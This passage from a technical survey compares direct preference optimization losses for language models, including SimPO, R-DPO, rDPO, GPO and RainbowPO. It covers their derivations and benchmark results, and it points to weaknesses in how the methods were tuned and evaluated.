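The experiments used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in two setups. In the Base setup, the team ran SFT on a public dialogue dataset, then trained on the existing UltraFeedback pairs. In the Instruct setup, the team started from the developers' own chat models and made new pairs. The chat model answered each UltraFeedback prompt five times, a small reward model, PairRM, scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected responses.

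Meng and colleagues searched four learning rates for every loss, as well as the loss's own settings. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. R-DPO adds a length penalty to DPO.

| Training | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
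| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 or 12.3 | 28.9 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

(The paper prints two different figures for CPO on Llama-3-Base.) RRHF and SLiC-HF, the other two losses, scored below DPO in all four setups.

SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, and its extra tuning can't explain gaps of this size. Its search covered up to 48 combinations of settings, against 12 for DPO, which gave it more chances of a lucky result. If all settings were equally good, the larger search would raise SimPO's best score over DPO's by only about 0.6 standard errors, which is less than a point here.

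On Arena-Hard, SimPO led DPO by 6.2 points with Mistral-Base and 7.5 with Llama-3-Base, but by only 1.2 with Llama-3-Instruct, where the confidence intervals overlap. The methods scored about the same on MT-Bench. According to the paper's abstract, SimPO does not substantially lengthen responses, but its AlpacaEval 2 answers were 13 to 26% longer than DPO's in three of the four setups. The win rates in the table correct for most of this difference in length.

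The rows between DPO and SimPO may be the more important result. IPO, KTO, CPO and ORPO all did worse than DPO in every setup on this measure, and R-DPO did slightly better than DPO in three. Meng and colleagues remark that many variants "do not empirically present an advantage over standard DPO". The remark is credible because, although they had an interest in weak rivals, a well-tuned DPO made their method look less impressive. KTO may deserve a higher score, since the team trained it with a different optimizer from the one used in the KTO paper.

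### Which parts account for the improvement

Removing length normalization cut the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9% on Mistral-Base and from 32.1% to 19.1% on Mistral-Instruct, both well below DPO. Without it, SimPO strongly raises the likelihood of long chosen responses, as CPO does, and the model learns to make long text likely. The correlation between a response's length and its average log-likelihood was 0.82 without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. On Mistral-Base, the model trained without normalization wrote long, repetitive answers. On Mistral-Instruct, its AlpacaEval 2 answers were slightly shorter than SimPO's but still much worse, so excess length doesn't fully explain the drop in win rate.

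The margin, γ, mattered less. Setting it to zero lowered scores by 4.7 points on Mistral-Base and by 1.2 on Mistral-Instruct, where the best γ was only 0.3. As γ increased, the share of held-out pairs the model ranked correctly kept rising, while the win rate rose and then fell. This is much like the pattern Chen and colleagues found for DPO, and is further evidence against treating correct ranking as the goal.

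In July 2024, Meng and colleagues added a more direct test of their diagnosis, in which they normalized DPO's log-ratios for length and kept the reference model.

| Training | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalization | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with target margin γ | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |

On Mistral-Base, length normalization alone closed 5.9 points of the 6.4-point gap between DPO and SimPO, even though DPO's reward was still a ratio to a reference model. The mismatch between reward and likelihood can't have mattered much there. Meng and colleagues attribute the gain to a strong length bias in the original UltraFeedback pairs, which normalization corrects. In the Mistral-Instruct pairs, the chosen and rejected responses have similar lengths, and normalization made DPO worse. Something else must explain SimPO's advantage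 there, possibly the mismatch.

The same update shows how much the labels matter. The team rescored the Llama-3-Instruct responses with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, and trained again. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, IPO's from 35.6% to 46.8% and SimPO's from 44.7% to 53.7%. DPO with the new labels beat SimPO with the old ones. SimPO's new settings, β = 10 and γ = 3, may account for part of its increase. With the new labels, DPO and SimPO tied at 47.5% without length control, and IPO and SimPO were nearly level on Arena-Hard, at 36.6% and 36.5%. Meng and colleagues conclude that a strong starting model and better data shrink the differences between losses.

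### Mathematics, knowledge and the learning rate

The appendices also report tests of specific skills. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the Llama-3-Instruct model scored 68.7% before preference training, 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO. SimPO did clearly worse than DPO on Llama-3-Base, scoring 31.5% against 38.7%, while the SFT model scored 46.3%. CPO, which includes an SFT term, never scored more than two points below the SFT model. Scores barely changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and usually improved on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

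Meng and colleagues suggest one possible cause, which is that the loss widens the gap without making the correct answer more likely. In mathematics a single token can make a right answer wrong, so two responses may be nearly identical, and lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other. Adding an SFT term to SimPO raised GSM8K from 55.7% to 64.1% in the July version but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

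After users of the released Llama-3 models complained about lost skills, the team tried lower learning rates. These tests gave the model no worked examples, so the scores differ from those above.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
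| SimPO, 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Halving the learning rate of the released model would have raised its GSM8K score by almost 20 points and lowered its AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 9. That 9-point drop is larger than the difference between DPO and SimPO in any of the four setups. The main comparison is also harder to interpret because the team chose the learning rate separately for each loss. A loss could score higher on chat benchmarks because its chosen rate sacrificed more of the model's other skills. SimPO has no KL penalty, so a low learning rate is one of the few things that keep the model near its starting point.

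### Choosing β and γ

SimPO has one more setting to choose than DPO. The first version of the paper recommended a β of 2 to 2.5, but two months later a β of 10 worked well. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why β is hard to set. Leaving γ aside, the weight of a pair in the gradient is βσ(−βd), where d is the average log-likelihood of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Raising β from 5 to 10 cuts this weight from 0.38 to 0.07 at d = 0.5, but raises it from 4.6 to 9.9 at d = −0.5. A large β therefore gives little weight to pairs that the model already separates and much more to those it misranks. Whether this helps depends on how many pairs of each kind the dataset has.

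Fan and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B with three values of γ. On pairs with a small reward gap, the win rate was 3.2% at γ = 6, 46.9% at γ = 3 and 49.5% at γ = 1. On pairs with a large gap, it stayed between 30% and 31.5%. They conclude that the right γ depends on the data, but much of the contrast may come from β, which they set to 2 for the small gaps and 10 for the large ones. At γ = 6, the small-gap model had to make a typical chosen token about 20 (e³) times as likely as a typical rejected one, while the large-gap model had to make it only 1.8 times as likely.

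The remedies so far mostly replace the fixed margin. ξ-DPO divides the difference between the average log-likelihoods by the absolute value of their sum, which cancels β and leaves one setting to choose from the initial distribution of the data. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps β at 2 and gives each pair its own γ between 0.3 and 1.6. Tuning alone doesn't always put SimPO ahead of DPO. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) searched over β, γ and the learning rate, and SimPO's average gain was still about one point smaller than DPO's.

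### Gemma 2 and the test with real users

The evidence for SimPO's lead comes mainly from judgments by GPT-4 models, and in the Instruct setup a model also labeled the training pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained this way scored 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2, higher than Claude 3 Opus at 40.5%, which is a reason to doubt that the benchmark measures overall ability.

In September 2024, Meng and colleagues applied DPO and SimPO to Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's chat model, with ArmoRM labels. The length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1% to 67.8% with DPO and to 72.4% with SimPO. On Arena-Hard the two were practically equal, at 58.9% and 59.1%. This time neither loss lowered GSM8K or MMLU scores much, and the learning rate made little difference. The team doesn't know why Gemma 2 behaved so differently from Llama 3.

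They then submitted the SimPO model to Chatbot Arena, where users' votes placed it 25th, the highest of any model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The original Gemma model ranked 36th. Users therefore preferred the trained model to the original, but GPT-4 Turbo had preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's own, which suggested a much higher rank. The team submitted only its best model, so there are no votes comparing it with the DPO version.

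## The many other objectives of 2024 and what they have in common

SimPO was one of many new losses in 2024. Most of the others are less well known, and most were meant to fix a specific fault that researchers had seen in DPO, such as answers that grew too long. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) groups these losses by research question, such as what the KL coefficient and the reference model do. Raheja and Pochhi instead classify them by the assumed preference model, the form of regularization and the source of the data. Grouping the losses by the fault each one addressed makes it easier to see why the formulas changed.

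### Answers that grow too long

Preference data lean slightly toward longer answers. In Anthropic's dialogues, the chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO exaggerates this small difference. Their Pythia-2.8B models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a lower β made them even longer.

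Their remedy, R-DPO, dates from March 2024. They subtract a length penalty α|y| from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeat DPO's derivation. The result is

L_R-DPO = −E[ log σ( βh + α|y_w| − α|y_l| ) ]

where h is the log-ratio gap from the IPO section, so βh is DPO's margin. The plus sign before α|y_w| may look wrong for a penalty. But the labels reflect everything people liked, including length, and the policy should learn only the rest. The length term accounts for part of each preference, which leaves less for the log-ratios to explain.

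In the invented pair from the first section, the chosen response has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 20. With α = 0.01, the length term is 0.2, so the margin rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.43β to 0.38β. If the shorter response were chosen, the weight would rise instead. *RainbowPO* gives this term a minus sign in its list of formulas, which would encourage longer responses.

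At a fixed β, the penalty shortened answers without a statistically significant change in win rate, as judged by GPT-4. Models trained with the penalty and a low β gave answers about as long as those from plain DPO at β = 0.5, but their win rates were almost 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries. They had also moved further from the reference model, so the penalty allowed more training without the usual growth in length.

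Park and colleagues also tracked two runs on the dialogues over two epochs. Plain DPO almost doubled the length of its answers and reached its best win rate in the first tenth of an epoch. The run with the penalty improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate, at less than 40% of plain DPO's KL divergence.

Park and colleagues' explanation for the growth in length is less convincing. DPO's implicit reward had little to do with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. They interpret this as exploitation of the implicit reward outside the training data. But some of the correlation would arise without any exploitation, because the log-ratio averaged over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which can't be negative and accumulates token by token. Longer answers would therefore tend to have higher implicit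 rewards anyway.

SimPO's length normalization followed in May. In September, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced LD-DPO, which changes how the likelihood of a long response enters the loss. The paper reports better results than existing methods, with outputs 10 to 40% shorter.

### Chosen responses that become less likely

DPO's loss can fall while both responses lose probability, provided the rejected one loses more. DPOP (DPO-Positive), from February 2024, adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

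L_DPOP = −E[ log σ( β( h − λ max(0, log( π_ref(y_w | x)/π_θ(y_w | x) )) ) ) ]

One of the policies in the first section had log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one, which gave it the same DPO loss, 0.554, as a policy that made the chosen response more likely. With λ = 5, DPOP subtracts 5 from the gap of 3 between those log-ratios. At β = 0.1, the margin becomes −0.2 and the loss rises to 0.798, above the 0.693 at the start of training. The next step gives six times as much weight to raising the log-probability of the chosen response as to lowering that of the rejected one.

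A new link function can't provide this protection. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), which calls the falling probability "likelihood displacement", writes DPO, IPO and SLiC as one loss that depends only on the log of π_θ(y_w)/π_θ(y_l), so a loss of this form can't penalize a drop in the chosen response's probability that leaves the ratio unchanged. DPOP's penalty and the SFT terms in CPO and ORPO can, because they depend only on the chosen response.

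### Labels that are wrong

Suppose a fraction ε of the labels point the wrong way. Write L(w, l) for the DPO loss on a pair as labeled, and L(l, w) for the loss with the two responses swapped. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, one of the DPO authors, proposed in 2023, averages the two:

L_cDPO = (1 − ε) L(w, l) + ε L(l, w)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, objected in March 2024 that this average is biased. Computed on noisy labels, it does not equal, even on average, the loss that clean labels would give. Their robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the second term and rescales:

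L_rDPO = [ (1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w) ] / (1 − 2ε)

If the true label is (w, l), it appears correctly in the data with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε. Averaging L_rDPO over these two cases cancels the L(l, w) terms and leaves L(w, l).

Of the two corrections, cDPO lowers the gradient weight on a pair and rDPO raises it. DPO's weight is βσ(−m), where m is the margin. The weight is β(σ(−m) − ε) in cDPO and β(σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε)) in rDPO. For the example pair with ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.33β for cDPO, 0.43β for DPO and 0.55β for rDPO. cDPO stops increasing the margin at log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 here, so it has a finite target like IPO. rDPO never stops, because its weight can't fall below 0.125β. If every pair has one label and the network can fit them all, rDPO's loss has no minimum, which makes it more exposed than DPO to the overfitting that IPO was designed to prevent.

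The theory behind rDPO covers policies that are log-linear in a fixed set of features. The bound on the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 when 10% of the labels are wrong and 5 when 40% are. Since the bound shrinks with the square root of the dataset size, making up for 40% wrong labels would take 25 times as much data. In experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogues, Chowdhury and colleagues found that high noise rates hurt DPO considerably and rDPO held up better than both DPO and cDPO. They assumed that errors are random and occur at a known rate. In practice, the rate has to be tuned, and annotators probably make more mistakes on close pairs.

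Data can also be noisy because the responses themselves are poor. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which proposes another loss for noisy data, tested this with film reviews by adding output from an untuned GPT-2-large to the SFT data. DPO then reached a much lower reward, even with the same preference pairs. Correcting for flipped labels would not help in that case.

### Other measures of distance

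DPO inherits the KL divergence from RLHF. f-DPO, which dates from September 2023, allows a whole family of alternatives. As Raheja and Pochhi define it, an f-divergence is the average of f(π/π_ref) over responses from the reference model, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The loss replaces the logarithm in DPO with the derivative of f:

L_f-DPO = −E[ log σ( β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l) ) ], with u = π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)

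For the KL divergence used in RLHF, f(u) = u log u and f′(u) = log u + 1. The ones cancel, which leaves the DPO objective. Forward KL, the KL divergence in the other direction, has f(u) = −log u and f′(u) = −1/u.

The RLHF divergence mainly penalizes a policy for giving responses that the reference model would rarely give, so the policy can concentrate on a few good ones. Forward KL mainly penalizes it for neglecting responses that the reference model would give, which should preserve variety. In an offline loss, however, forward KL can give a lower loss to a policy that makes both responses less likely. At β = 0.1, the policy with log-ratios of 2 and −1 has a loss of 0.57, while the one with log-ratios of −1 and −4 has a loss of only 0.006. The chosen response's implicit reward, −β/u_w, can't rise above zero, but the rejected response's reward has no lower limit, so most of the possible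 reduction in loss comes from making rejected responses extremely unlikely.

### Implicit rewards without a fixed level

Because DPO uses only the difference between two implicit rewards, their absolute level can drift. NCA (noise contrastive alignment), from February 2024, fixes the level by evaluating each reward separately. With r_w and r_l for DPO's implicit rewards, its loss for a preference pair is

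L_NCA = −log σ(r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_l)

The first term raises the chosen response's reward and the second lowers it. They balance at r_w = log 2, or about 0.69, so the chosen response's reward has a finite target, while the loss always pushes the rejected response's reward down. The example pair's rewards of 0.2 and −0.1 give a loss of 1.32. If both log-ratios were 30 lower, NCA's loss would rise to 2.91, but DPO's would stay at 0.554 and KTO's would barely change.

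APO (anchored preference optimization), from August 2024, comes in several versions. One raises the chosen response's reward and lowers the rejected one's. Another lowers both, for when the model already writes better answers than the chosen responses in the data. *Cal-DPO*, from December 2024, keeps DPO's loss and adds a calibration term for the implicit rewards. The same term can also be added to IPO and SLiC.

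### A fixed β and a fixed reference model

DPO applies the same β to every pair. MallowsPO, from May 2024, multiplies the margin by a factor that depends on the prompt:

L_MallowsPO = −E[ log σ( φ(x) βh ) ], with φ(x) = −log H(x)

H(x) is a normalized measure of how uncertain the reference model is about each next token in the two responses. If H is 0.2, the factor φ is 1.61 and the example pair's margin grows from 0.3 to 0.48, while if H is 0.8, the factor is 0.22 and the margin shrinks to 0.07. In effect, β is higher for prompts with one obvious kind of answer and lower for open-ended ones. WPO, another 2024 method, also gives different pairs different weights. ODPO, from February 2024, instead subtracts an offset that grows with the quality gap between the two responses.

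Two methods from spring 2024, sDPO and TR-DPO, update the reference model during training. If a copy of the current policy becomes the new reference, every log-ratio returns to zero. The example pair's loss rises from 0.554 back to 0.693 and its weight from 0.43β back to 0.5β, so the policy can move further from its starting point than it would with a fixed reference.

### A count of the variants

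No official list of DPO variants exists, and the number depends on what one counts. In a September 2024 survey, Winata and colleagues gave separate subsections to IPO, RSO, f-DPO, KTO, ODPO, Mallows-DPO, LR-DPO and CPO, among others. LR-DPO is another name for R-DPO, so adding up the names in different surveys would count some losses twice.

The two method tables in *RainbowPO* are a better starting point. Besides DPO and RainbowPO itself, they list ten variants: IPO, f-DPO, KTO, CPO, ORPO, SimPO, R-DPO, ODPO, WPO and MallowsPO. This count excludes SLiC-HF, which came before DPO, and RSO, which mainly changes how the pairs are selected. The paper's discussion of future work mentions three more, sDPO, TR-DPO and robust DPO. Adding RainbowPO, conservative DPO, DPOP, NCA, APO, BCO, MPO, Cal-DPO, LD-DPO and the distributionally robust loss for noisy data makes 23 by the end of 2024. This is a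 minimum, since it includes only losses with a name or a paper of their own and ignores most versions for images, speech or feedback on single steps.

### GPO and the choice of link function

While these losses were appearing, other researchers looked for general formulas. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, a DeepMind paper from February, treated reward modeling as binary classification, in which a model predicts which of two responses won. Statisticians have long trained classifiers with smooth losses that stand in for the number of errors. Tang and colleagues apply such a function f to β times the log-ratio gap:

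L_GPO = E[ f(βh) ]

The function f must slope downward at zero so that training begins by widening the gap. With z = βh, three standard choices of f give existing methods, and three others matched no existing method at the time.

| Function | f(z) | Effect on the gap when z is above 1 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | Keeps widening it, ever more weakly | DPO |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | Stops | SLiC, without its SFT term |
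| Squared | (z − 1)² | Narrows it again | IPO |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | Keeps widening it, ever more weakly | None |
| Truncated quadratic | (max(0, 1 − z))² | Stops | None |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | Keeps widening it, ever more weakly | None |

IPO's original τ is half the β used here. The Savage loss isn't convex, although Tang and colleagues call the family convex. It stays between 0 and 1 and flattens out for badly ranked pairs, much like KTO's loss. They also prove that minimizing each loss gives the policy RLHF would reach with a reward model fitted by the same function. Any textbook classification loss can therefore become a preference loss with a derivation, and later in 2024 researchers had a language model propose more candidates.

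GPO applies its function f to the model's own margin, whereas ΨPO applies Ψ to the probability that people prefer a response. The two are easy to confuse, and Raheja and Pochhi print GPO's formula under the name ΨPO.

The general form also shows where the regularization in these losses comes from. For a small gap, a Taylor expansion gives

E[ f(βh) ] ≈ f(0) + f′(0) β E[h] + ½ f″(0) β² E[h²]

The second term on the right rewards a wider gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The third penalizes the square of the gap and so holds the policy near the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) compares the second term to a reward signal and the third to a KL penalty. The strength of the third term relative to the second depends on the ratio of f″(0) to −f′(0), which is ½ for DPO and 1 for IPO. Near the start of training, DPO at a given β therefore regularizes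 about as strongly as IPO at half that β.

Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the squared term has the same form as that of the KL divergence, except that the responses come from the dataset instead of the current policy. The squared term therefore doesn't measure how the policy changes on responses missing from the dataset, as in the IPO counterexamples. In a toy example with mixtures of bell curves, the squared term had several local minima far from the reference distribution, so reducing it did not always reduce the KL divergence. When they trained language models to summarize text, the squared term and the KL divergence rose together while the policy stayed close to the reference model, but they became less closely related once it had moved away.

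The small-gap expansion is inaccurate near the end of training. At IPO's minimum, z is 1, which is too large for the approximation. The exponential loss has the same ratio as IPO, 1, but in the experiments it allowed about as much drift at high β as the logistic loss. The drift depended on whether f keeps widening the gap once the pair is well separated, as the exponential and logistic losses do.

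In their main comparison, Tang and colleagues trained on summarization with all six functions and a wide range of β values, and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. With every function, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. The peaks were similar in height and came at similar KL divergences. The best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and mostly about 10 for the others. In a second test, in which PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries, the functions again performed about equally well, and β mattered more than the choice of function. Within this family, changing the link function mostly has the same effect as changing β, at least for summarization.

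### RainbowPO's seven components

GPO varies only the link function. *RainbowPO* (ICLR 2025) breaks its own loss and ten earlier ones into seven components: length normalization, the link function, a margin (called "home advantage"), the reference policy, contextual scaling such as MallowsPO's factor, rejection sampling and an SFT loss.

The paper's main table shows how few components each loss changes. Of the ten earlier losses, only ORPO and SimPO normalize for length, and only ODPO and SimPO have a margin. Most use DPO's logistic link, but SLiC-HF uses a hinge link, IPO uses a squared link, and RSO uses either a hinge or a logistic link. CPO, ORPO and SimPO need no reference model, and the other seven use the SFT model. WPO and MallowsPO scale each pair by context, which ORPO does implicitly. Only RSO uses rejection sampling, and SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO include an SFT loss. DPO, the baseline,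 has none of these additions. RainbowPO combines length normalization, the logistic link, contextual scaling and a reference policy that mixes the SFT model with a margin.

The options in this table allow 288 combinations, even without counting numerical settings, but the options are not entirely independent. For example, the table lists no margin for IPO, but IPO's squared link already contains a target for the gap.

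The team tested the components on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, making preference pairs the same way the SimPO team made its ArmoRM-labeled pairs. For rejection sampling, the model wrote more than the usual five answers to each prompt, and an answer's chance of staying a candidate depended on its reward rank. The table below gives the average change, in percentage points, over four AlpacaEval 2 win rates (GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B as judges, each with and without length control).

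| Component | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalized DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +1.76 | – |
| Mixed reference policy | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Contextual scaling | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Rejection sampling | +0.09 | −0.93 |
| Margin | −0.74 | −0.51 |
| Squared link | −1.21 | not tested |
| SFT loss | not tested | −2.26 |

The paper calls four components effective but doesn't list them together, so they must be the four with positive numbers in the first column. The standard error of a single win rate is between 0.7 and 1.5 points, so only length normalization clearly helped by itself. Adding rejection sampling to length-normalized DPO made the results worse, so the final method combines only the other three components.

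RainbowPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.92% to 51.66%. About two-thirds of this gain came from ordinary DPO, which reached 41.88% after three epochs. Length normalization brought the figure to 44.27%, the mixed reference policy to 47.45%, a longer learning-rate warm-up to 48.52% and contextual scaling to 51.66%. The size of each step depends on the order in which the components are added. Removing the mixed reference policy from the finished method lowered the score by only 1.1 points with GPT-4 as the judge, and raised it slightly with Llama-3-70B as the judge. The experiments cover one starting model and one benchmark, and the team tuned the settings one after another, so the ranking of the components could change in other setups.

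### ORPO as an early form of SimPO

Breaking the losses into components also revealed a close relationship between ORPO and SimPO. ORPO's preference term compares the odds of two responses. Let p_w and p_l be their length-normalized probabilities, and define

g(p) = log( p/(1 − p) ) − log( p/p_l )/(1 − p_l)

The derivative of g is (1/p) · [ 1/(1 − p) − 1/(1 − p_l) ]. It is positive when p is above p_l, so g(p_w) is at least g(p_l) whenever the chosen response has the higher normalized probability. Written out, this means

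log( odds(y_w | x)/odds(y_l | x) ) ≥ ( log p_w − log p_l )/(1 − p_l)

The right-hand side is SimPO's difference in average log-probabilities, multiplied by 1/(1 − p_l). Applying −log σ to it gives an upper bound on ORPO's preference term, and the two are nearly equal when the difference is small. ORPO's term is therefore close to SimPO without a margin, with a β that varies from pair to pair.

The proof in *RainbowPO* assumes that the chosen response has the higher normalized probability, but the inequality holds without it because g has its minimum at p_l. In the example pair, the chosen response has the lower probability (p_w = 0.301, p_l = 0.317), and ORPO's preference term of 0.7300 is still below the bound of 0.7304. The implied β is 1/(1 − 0.317) = 1.46, below the values of 2 to 10 that worked for SimPO.

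ORPO came out in March 2024, two months before SimPO. It performed much worse than SimPO in the SimPO team's tests, but that doesn't contradict the derivation, because in practice ORPO's SFT term outweighs its preference term. An SFT loss was also the most harmful addition in the RainbowPO tests.

### SimPO's margin as a reference model

A second derivation in *RainbowPO* concerns SimPO's target margin γ. Imagine a reference policy π_γ that ranks every pair in the dataset correctly and by the same amount:

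(1/|y_w|) log π_γ(y_w | x) − (1/|y_l|) log π_γ(y_l | x) = γ/β

(The paper writes γ where the algebra requires γ/β.) Using π_γ as the reference model in length-normalized DPO adds exactly −γ to the sigmoid's argument, which turns the loss into SimPO's. On this reading, SimPO has an imaginary reference model that always ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. No such model can exist if the preferences are circular, because no set of scores can reproduce them.

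For the example pair with β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the imaginary model favors the chosen response by 0.25 per token. The real reference model favors the rejected one by 0.15, since its average log-probabilities are −1.25 for the chosen response and −1.10 for the rejected one. RainbowPO averages the two models, with weight α on the real one. At α = 0.25, the value in RainbowPO's best settings, the mixture favors the chosen response by 0.15 per token. The policy favors the rejected response by 0.05. The loss is therefore 0.60 with the real reference model, 0.91 with the mixture and 1.04 with SimPO.

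This reading could explain why a margin helps SimPO but not DPO. DPO's reference model already sets a margin for each pair, whereas SimPO has only γ. Mixing the two raised length-normalized DPO's GPT-4-judged, length-controlled win rate by 3.2 points, which gives the idea some support.

RainbowPO remarks that the connection between ORPO and SimPO had gone unnoticed in the literature, and that many methods "may overlap in contributed directions without awareness". It points this out in the hope of preventing repeated work. However, the SimPO paper had already tested ORPO as a rival, and RainbowPO's list of formulas, partly modeled on one in that paper, gives ORPO's normalized probability just above SimPO's loss. The shared use of normalized probability was visible, but nobody seems to have worked out how close the two losses were.

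Some papers also made overlapping claims to be first. In March 2024, Park and colleagues described their work as the first to study the length problem in DPO. Six months later, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* claimed to propose "for the first time" that DPO's optimization process is sensitive to length.

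## Testing the variants against each other, 2024 to 2026

The results in the papers that introduced these losses can't be combined into a ranking. IPO was tested on bandit problems and CPO on translation. The KTO, ORPO and SimPO teams all tested chat models, but they started from different models, used different preference data and compared the answers with different baselines. They also put very different amounts of work into DPO, which they all aimed to outperform. The KTO team trained every method at DPO's default learning rate, one of the ORPO team's DPO models produced outputs that couldn't be evaluated, and the SimPO team tuned every loss.

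In April 2024, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues made an early attempt at a neutral test in *Insights into Alignment*. They trained Mistral-7B models with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on the same UltraFeedback pairs, evaluated them on 13 benchmarks, and concluded that KTO consistently did best. However, when they started from an instruction-tuned model, IPO had the highest MT-Bench score at 7.60, while DPO and KTO tied at 7.51 and CPO scored 7.08. The differences among the top three are too small to rank them on this benchmark.

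The differences were much larger without SFT. KTO scored 6.1 on MT-Bench and CPO 6.06, but DPO scored only 4.92 and IPO 3.11. This is unsurprising, since CPO contains an SFT term and KTO contains something close to one. Gorbatovski and colleagues later criticized the comparison for covering few methods at one model size and for keeping β fixed.

### How much DPO depends on its settings

A fixed β is a serious weakness because DPO is very sensitive to its value. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that people didn't find the data and settings that made DPO work until about the fall of 2023, several months after the DPO paper came out.

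In October 2026, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues measured DPO's sensitivity to the learning rate and β in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, varying these two settings while keeping the loss the same. They compared the results partly by Elo rating, in which a difference in points corresponds to a probability of winning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, which means the better model would win 84.5% of comparisons. The gain from DPO over the SFT model was only 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate. The worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point. A researcher who happened to use such settings for the DPO baseline could make almost any new loss look like an improvement.

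The best learning rate and β depended on the model's size and the preference data. Mahadik and colleagues tried the same nine combinations of the two settings at every model size and ranked them by chat performance. The two smallest models had similar rankings, as did the three largest, but every correlation between the two groups was negative, from −0.72 to −0.13. When they replaced the preference data with UltraFeedback, the best combination on the original data became the worst of the nine at both 8 and 14 billion parameters.

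The best learning rate also depended on what was being tested. At 4 billion parameters, it was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat benchmarks and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for fixed tests of mathematics, knowledge and common sense. Meng and colleagues saw the opposite with Llama 3, where higher rates improved chat scores but lowered mathematics scores. A comparison that reports only one kind of benchmark can therefore favor whichever loss happened to be trained at a learning rate that suits that benchmark.

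Validation loss took the least compute to use, but it was a poor guide to good settings. On average, the setting with the lowest validation loss finished about halfway between the best and worst results. Short trial runs were more useful, since the ranking of the settings after about 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking. Each setting had only one training run, so chance accounts for some of the differences, though probably not for a gap of 295 points.

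### Eight losses with equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues tried to give every loss the same chance. Their paper, which appeared at ICML 2026, compares DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO, NCA, Cal-DPO, APO-Zero and ASFT. APO-Zero is the version of APO that raises the chosen response's reward and lowers the rejected one's. ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) is a relative of ORPO that judges the odds of each response separately:

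L_ASFT = E[ −log P(y_w | x) − λ( log σ( log odds(y_w | x) ) + log σ( −log odds(y_l | x) ) ) ]

ORPO and ASFT had to change before they could join the comparison. Both merge SFT with preference training, and neither has a β. The team moved SFT into a separate stage, kept only the preference term for the second stage and multiplied the log-odds by β. ORPO's second stage then has the loss

−log σ( β log odds(y_w | x) − β log odds(y_l | x) )

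To check whether the change was fair, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B with different versions of ORPO. They used UltraFeedback for both stages, so the extra SFT stage added no new data. They kept β at 1 for ORPO.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
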